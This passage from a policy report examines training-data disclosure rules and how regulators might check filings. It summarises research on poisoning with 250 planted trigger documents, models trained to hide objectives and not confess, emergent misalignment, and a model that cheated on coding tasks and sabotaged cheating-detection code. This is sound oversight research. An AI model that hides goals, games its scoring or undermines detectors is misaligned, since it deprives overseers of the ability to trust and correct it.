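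In California, developers had even more freedom. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's AB 2013 document lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, all in general terms. Google posted one short statement covering its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail of the three, including some on how it acquired and processed data. Popular AI describes xAI's posting as another list of broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Orr points out that copyright owners could not learn from OpenAI's document whether OpenAI had used their work. The statute requires only a high-level summary, so developers may well have complied.

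Developers can be vague about training data even in court. At a hearing in September 2026, copyright owners suing Meta pointed out that it had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge was sceptical but did not find that Meta had hidden anything, and a company can fail to recognise magazines among billions of unlabelled files. The owners could still challenge the list before a judge with the power to order a better one, an option that a reader who doubts an AB 2013 summary doesn't have.

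Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues on Techdirt that California's AB 412 would require developers to provide information that often does not exist. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of the works it has registered, and a software company can register its code without showing it to the public. A developer could therefore have a complete copy of its training data and still not know which items are registered. Any filing rule should distinguish between questions a developer can answer from its own data and those that depend on somebody else's records.

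### Levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what outsiders receive.

| Level | What the developer provides | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Sources, sizes and filters, and who supplied or labelled the data | Whether any particular document is in the data |
| Membership query | A yes-or-no answer about a document that someone submits | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |
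| Sample | Some of the data itself | Rare items, and whether the sample is typical |
| Full access | All the data from one or more stages of training | Why the developer chose it |

The EU summary and the disclosure required by AB 2013 only describe the training data. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires. Under AB 2013, for example, a novelist can learn that the data includes copyrighted works but not whether it includes hers.

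The gap grew during the legislative process. An early version of AB 2013 would have required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that the terms were vague and trade secrets had too little protection, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. The amendments made the bill easier to pass but less effective at achieving its supporters' aims.

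Companies can also give false information even when a law specifies the right things to disclose. Shen and colleagues' evidence for this "enforcement gap" comes from food labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model. In 1994, the FDA tested random samples of food and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

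Competitors, rather than regulators, have done some of the policing of product labels. In 2014, the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a drink that contained very little pomegranate. AI companies would find it harder to police each other this way, because they can't test a rival's model for its training data as a laboratory can test juice for its ingredients.

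Shen and colleagues conclude that laws should not require disclosures that nobody can currently verify unless the laws also provide a way to do so. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most of the useful questions about training data. An unverified answer still has some value if lying to the regulator is an offence, because a developer's employees know the truth and documents can surface years later. Premanufacture notices also contain many forecasts that EPA can't confirm when it receives them.

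### Checking a filing

A regulator would want to know that the developer used the data it declared and that the declaration was complete. Completeness is much harder to establish.

The regulator could check the developer's description against a random sample of the training documents. As with model tests, a 95% chance of finding at least one example of something requires a sample of about three divided by its share of the data. Suppose a developer trains on 15 billion documents, including 20,000 laboratory protocols on growing pathogens. The protocols are about one document in 750,000, so the regulator would have to examine about 2.25 million documents for that chance of finding one. A sample of 4,000, the minimum in China's 2024 standard, would have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

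If the developer instead put the protocols in a fine-tuning set of 200,000 examples, they would make up a tenth of it, and a sample of 30 documents would be enough. Sampling therefore works best on small, late-stage datasets, which the EU form describes least. For larger datasets, searching everything with software is better. Neither method can find a collection that the developer left out of the files it handed over.

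In the 1970s, the American company Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories faked or botched many of the safety studies it sold to chemical and drug companies. Auditors judged about 70% of the 867 studies they reviewed to be invalid. The FDA and EPA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which require laboratories to keep raw data and let inspectors see it. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to keep their crawl logs, purchase contracts, filtering code and a fixed copy of each dataset for inspection.

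Inspectors could use such records to look for omissions. They could also compare the declared data with the computing power used, since training a model takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

A model with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train must have processed about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer had declared only 10 trillion, inspectors could ask about the other five trillion. The developer might explain that it used some of the data twice, or that only part of the model processes each token, as in many current designs. This check could reveal a large hidden archive but not the protocols, which at 5,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.001% of the total.

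Inspections can also miss copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues note that a court has let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data, and that a non-technical inspector would probably search for exact phrases. Such a search would miss paraphrases and translations, so a developer could keep the substance of a book in its data and still pass inspection.

Outsiders can use a membership test to try to work out whether a finished model was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict text from their training data better than other text, so a tester compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts similar text that can't have been in the training data. The difference is often too small to be useful, because a model trained on trillions of tokens retains little of most documents. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models reproduced passages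 word for word without having trained on them, so even an exact copy doesn't prove that a model trained on the text.

False alarms would be a serious problem for a regulator that tested many works. Suppose it tested 10,000 books, the developer had secretly used 100 of them, and the test caught half of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The regulator would flag 50 books correctly and 99 wrongly. That result might justify asking the developer questions, but not imposing a fine.

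A more reliable way to check whether a model was trained on a document is to mark the document in advance. An author or data supplier can plant a unique string in it, like the canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for hazardous texts, and later test whether the model recognises the string. The string has to survive the developer's filters and appear often enough for the model to learn it, and a developer that finds it can delete it and keep the rest of the document. The method also can't help with documents that developers collected before they were marked.

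A developer could make a cryptographic commitment to its dataset before training by sending the regulator a hash, a short string computed from the data that changes if the data is altered. To make random checks practical, the developer would hash each document, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one was left. The regulator would keep that final hash and could later ask for any document by number. The developer would send the document with the few hashes needed to recompute the final one, which for 15 billion documents is only 34. The developer could not swap a document after learning which one the regulator wanted.

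This proves that the developer has not changed the file, but not that it trained the model on that file, or only on that file. To prove that, the developer would have to show mathematically that every training step used only the committed data. Researchers have built such proofs for small models. In 2024, one of the fastest systems took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for a very large number of steps. Training on secure chips that certify what they run could be cheaper, but the regulator would have to trust the chipmaker.

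Hashes are also too exact for some purposes. Changing one comma in a document produces a different hash, so a regulator with only the hash of a banned document could not recognise a lightly edited copy. The developer would also have to commit to the text generated during reinforcement learning in batches, as the model produced it.

**Whistleblowers and litigants.** A company's employees, suppliers and data workers may know that a filing is false. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from such people for facts that testing the model could not reveal, such as whether individuals consented to the use of their data.

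Lawsuits can reveal information that companies did not report to regulators, sometimes decades later. TSCA requires a company to tell EPA promptly if it learns that a chemical presents a substantial risk. According to EPA, DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA, a PFAS chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and did not report it. EPA learned of the evidence two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. DuPont settled EPA's case in 2005 for $16.5 million.

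In the early 1990s, EPA offered a limited amnesty that capped penalties for companies that searched their own files for unreported studies. The companies submitted more than 10,000 reports. An AI regulator could offer similar terms to developers that correct old filings, particularly for models they built before anyone required them to keep records.

Employees need protection if they are to speak up. California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers who report serious safety risks, but only if their job is to manage those risks, so it would probably not cover a contractor who labels data. Even a well-protected whistleblower can report only what somebody noticed. If a crawler picked up the protocols among billions of other pages and nobody searched for them, the company's filing would omit them and no employee would know.

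## What training data can reveal about a model's behaviour

An overseer who got past these obstacles and had an accurate account of everything that went into a model would still have to work out what the model was likely to do. Researchers have studied the link between training data and behaviour by changing the data and measuring how the model changes. Most of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, because training a large model repeatedly costs too much. Their results suggest that training data is a fairly good guide to what a model knows but a much less reliable guide to how it will behave.

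### Removing dangerous knowledge

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that remove a subject from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text, and for others they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8.4% of the main corpus.

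The researchers then asked the models questions about virology, genetic engineering and similar topics. The questions are harmless, but answering them correctly indicates knowledge relevant to weapons. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. On this one, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. In a stricter version that did not let the models compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

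The filtered models were also hard to retrain. The researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added after training. An account of how a developer filtered its pretraining data would therefore be useful to a regulator of open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned such filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

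Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. A description of the training data is therefore a weaker guide to the behaviour of a model that can search the web.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents. When whole documents were removed, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When only words and phrases were removed, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about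 one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests how much a model learns from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it. A developer listing its datasets would have described those documents as English. Similarly, a developer could truthfully report that it had excluded every virology paper, even though its model had learned some virology from news stories and forum posts.

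It is uncertain how far these results extend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data that has passed a filter. Filtering may also work poorly where harmful and useful skills overlap. Defending a computer network takes much the same knowledge as attacking one, so a developer could not easily use filtering to remove the hacking skills that the US government tests for.

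### Text about AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Some models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were easier to provoke. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly argue that a model may need to have seen racism to recognise and counter it.

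Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in this text. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

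The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to the model's own. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not those in the second.

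| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

An overseer who knew about the last model's extra documents could have predicted that it would do better. Much of the benefit remained after later training. When both models were given the same fine-tuning and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

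The overseer would have misjudged the third model, which was trained on stories of AI behaving badly but did better after fine-tuning than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm remained after fine-tuning. The effect of these documents therefore depended on when they were used in training, which the EU summary would not show.

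These were simple tests of small models. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also measured choices between two written options instead of actions.

### Scoring a fine-tuning set in advance

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer or regulator to examine every example. The best-known method for doing so uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations when the model shows a trait, such as flattery, with those when it does not. The difference is the persona vector for that trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract this vector automatically from a plain description of the trait.

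To score a training example, they compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = *v* · (activations for the answer in the data − activations for the model's own answer)

Suppose the answers in a dataset average 4 on the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1. The score is the difference, 3, so training would probably make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers also average 4, the score is 0 and training should change its flattery little. The same examples can therefore affect different models differently, so a regulator needs access to the model as well as the data.

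*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this score and several related methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It used four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or objectionable opinions. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less "evil" or flattering, as judged by another model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, so 200,000 would take about eight hours at that speed.

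The method can flag examples that an ordinary content filter misses, since a flattering answer need not contain anything offensive. Such examples matter because a dataset concentrated on one trait can greatly change a model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. The experiments also suggest that the directions are not fully separate, because changing a model along one of them also changed how it handled harmful requests. A score for one trait may therefore partly reflect another. The method also covers only the traits that someone has thought to score.

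### Auditors with and without the data

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, to test whether auditors could find it. The objective was to please the automated graders used in the model's training, even where users would not want the result. The researchers asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to look for anything worrying. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

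This contest is the most direct evidence that access to training data helps an overseer. The data included documents describing the graders' quirks, so a team could search it and find the explanation in plain English. But the successful teams also used behavioural tests and tools for examining the model's internals. They received the weights and the data together, and only one team received neither, so the contest does not show how much each contributed.

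In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which no auditor had the training data. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the investigator with some models and hindered it with others.

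Reading the data would probably have been much easier. For half the models, the researchers used 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. Someone who opened ten at random would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one demonstration, though they might not have recognised a subtle one. A trait that a developer created by accident would be harder to find, since the examples that caused it would not be in one place.

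### Broad effects from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since reproduced it with bad medical, financial and career advice. The wider misbehaviour did not appear when Betley and colleagues presented the flawed code as material for a class, so the framing of the examples mattered as well as their content.

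In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned. An overseer who read this dataset would foresee bad career advice but might not expect the model to become hostile in general. The worst-looking examples would not necessarily do the most damage either. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained again.

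| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The fifth with the most estimated influence on misalignment | About 40% |
| The fifth with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

In the last row, removing bad advice made the model worse because the remaining examples were more potent on average. In the same experiment, training on as little as 5% of the examples was enough to produce misalignment rates between 20% and 60%, depending on which ones the researchers chose.

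The researchers also tried a standard safety classifier, which separates bad advice from good almost perfectly. Removing the examples it rated most harmful hardly changed the result. So a filter can reliably recognise harmful text and still be poor at predicting which text will change the model. All of the roughly 11 models they tested became misaligned when trained on such data, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. Scores calculated on one model were less useful for filtering another's data.

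Even good data can cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. One possible reason is that any narrow fine-tuning can weaken the effects of a model's earlier safety training. No reviewer would reject a set of well-regarded chemistry answers, so only a test of the finished model would reveal the problem.

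Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning, using its activations on the questions before fine-tuning. The activations accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores.

### Traits hidden in synthetic data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally did not occur when the two models had different starting weights.

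Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments on open-weight models, the trait passed from teacher to student only for some sizes of add-on, and the effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

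These results make subliminal learning seem less of a risk in pretraining, where developers adjust all the weights. But many businesses fine-tune models with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had also already found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through the company's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects without training the model. They averaged the model's activations over the dataset, added that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. The table shows how often a model with 14 billion parameters named each favourite.

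| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third gets the direction right but greatly understates the change, and the fourth is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried the method at several strengths and reported the best result, but a regulator could not pick the best result without already knowing the answer. Keyword searches and a review by another AI model flagged none of the four datasets, which is unsurprising because the researchers had used similar checks to remove obvious clues when they built them.

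The most useful thing for a regulator to know about this kind of data is which model generated it, but the EU summary does not have to name the model if it is unreleased. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a version of a model without its safety training could generate dangerous data to train a successor, even if the public version would refuse.

### A few hundred documents

Some risks come from a tiny part of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied whether an attacker could plant a hidden response to a trigger phrase by slipping documents into a training set. They used a harmless response, gibberish, and trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times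 as much clean text as the smallest.

The same 250 planted documents were enough at every model size tested, though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning tests on finished models. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Nobody has shown publicly that the number of documents needed stays constant for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

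Sampling the training data would almost certainly miss the planted documents. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model would have been trained on about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million would be planted. An inspector would have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of finding a planted one. Testers of the finished model would have to guess the trigger. Reports on who could alter the data sources, and on how the developer checked them for tampering, might be more useful to an overseer than a description of the text.

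### Tracing behaviour back to data

After an incident, an overseer could ask which data had caused the behaviour. Data attribution tries to answer this by estimating each training example's effect. Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time, and the gradient for an example gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would best fit it. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes one common method, called TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training:

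influence of an example ≈ sum over saved copies of the model of (learning rate × gradient for the example · gradient for the behaviour)

If the two gradients point the same way, the score is positive and training on the example strengthened the behaviour. If they point in opposite directions, the example weakened it. Influence functions, which are more elaborate methods, also adjust for how the rest of the data shapes the model.

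Paulo and colleagues checked their scores by retraining, the most convincing test, but they worked with only a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to compute influence functions for 1,000 examples on a small model. At that rate, 15 billion pretraining documents would take about 550 years. A developer could use more chips or search only a likely subset of the documents, but it could not routinely trace every complaint back through its whole corpus.

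The scores can also be misleading. Kowal and colleagues cite findings that attribution often picks out text that only shares words with the model's answer, and that simple word matching can trace facts just as well. They reduce the problem by measuring influence on a trait, such as flattery, instead of on a single answer. *DebugLM* (2026) says attribution also becomes unstable when a model is trained in several stages with different data and aims, as nearly all leading models are. It proposes training a model from the start to associate its sources with labels, so that investigators would not have to reconstruct the link between its behaviour and its data later.

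Attribution requires the model's weights and training data, and TracIn also requires copies of the model saved during training. A regulator could ask developers to keep these and to run attribution after a serious incident. That would make the training record more useful, but it would help little in deciding whether to release a model.

### Tasks and scoring rules

Most of these experiments used text that existed before training began. Reinforcement learning with automatically scored tasks is now common at leading AI companies, but Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effects they found would persist after it. Researchers call the training material for this method an environment, which consists of a task, a scoring program and the tools the model may use. The scoring program can matter more than any text the developer collected.

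In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training environments, choosing tasks where it could score highly by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved elsewhere and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

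Here a short instruction changed the model's character while the tasks stayed the same. A dataset list would not include the instruction or the flaw in the scoring. To foresee the result, an overseer would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the instructions and some of the model's attempts, but it could work from a sample. If cheating worked in 2% of a developer's 5,000 coding tasks, testing 150 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the flawed tasks.

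Attribution may eventually help here too. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies it to a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, scoring the model's own attempts as the training examples. A developer would have to save those attempts, which can add up to a huge amount of text that there is no other reason to keep.

### Comparison with predicting toxicity

Predictions about what a model will know resemble EPA's predictions of toxicity to fish, which are among the agency's more reliable. Models learn virology mainly from text about virology, so removing that text has similar effects across experiments. Predictions about a model's conduct are less reliable, more like judging the toxicity of hexane from that of heptane, a very similar molecule. Training on insecure code caused broad misbehaviour in one setting but not in another that differed only in how the request was worded.

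The effect of a dataset also depends on the model trained on it. Regulators have agreed factors for applying a rat study to people, but none exist for applying results from one model to another. Nief and colleagues could pass on animal preferences to some open-weight models but not to Llama 3.1, and Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores carried over only partly between models. A developer would therefore be relying on a weak comparison if it argued, as in REACH's read-across, that a dataset was safe because an earlier model had trained on it without trouble.

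EPA believes its models tend to overestimate risk. Reviews of training data can easily underestimate it, which is also a worse kind of error, because the chemistry answers, the number sequences and most samples containing a few planted documents would look harmless. An overseer could sensibly use a data report to choose which tests to run first, but should not skip tests because the report shows no problems.

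### What each level of disclosure would have exposed

In the table below, a summary means something like the EU form, a dataset list names every dataset and its size, and a sample is about 4,000 random items from each stage of training. Full access includes a way to search the data. Only Marks and colleagues compared auditors with different access, so the other entries are inferences from how the researchers built their data.

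| Experiment and risk | Summary | Dataset list | Sample | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: knowledge relevant to biological weapons | No, unless it described the filter | Only if a specialised collection was named | Yes, since a keyword filter flagged 8.4% of documents | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues: text about AI affects conduct | No | Only if the invented documents had their own entry | Yes, though not the effect after fine-tuning | Yes, with the same limit |
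| Kowal and colleagues: fine-tuning strengthens a trait | No | No | Yes, most reliably with the model as well | Yes, most reliably with the model as well |
| Marks and colleagues: hidden objective | No | Possibly, from the titles | Probably | Yes, for the three teams that also had the weights |
| Paulo and colleagues: bad advice causes broad misbehaviour | No | No | The bad advice, but not how far its effects would spread | The same, plus a ranking of examples if the overseer also had the model |
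| Zhang and colleagues: upvoted chemistry answers cause some misbehaviour | No | No | No | Not by reading the data |
| Cloud and colleagues: traits passed on through numbers | Only a warning, if it named the generating model | Only a warning, if it named the generating model | Not by reading it | Not by reading it; Wang and colleagues' method, which needs the model, gave mixed results |
| Souly and colleagues: 250 planted documents | No | No | Almost certainly not | Only if the overseer knew what to search for |
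| MacDiarmid and colleagues: cheating on scored tasks | No | No | Yes, if it included scoring rules and the model's attempts | Yes, if it included scoring rules and the model's attempts |
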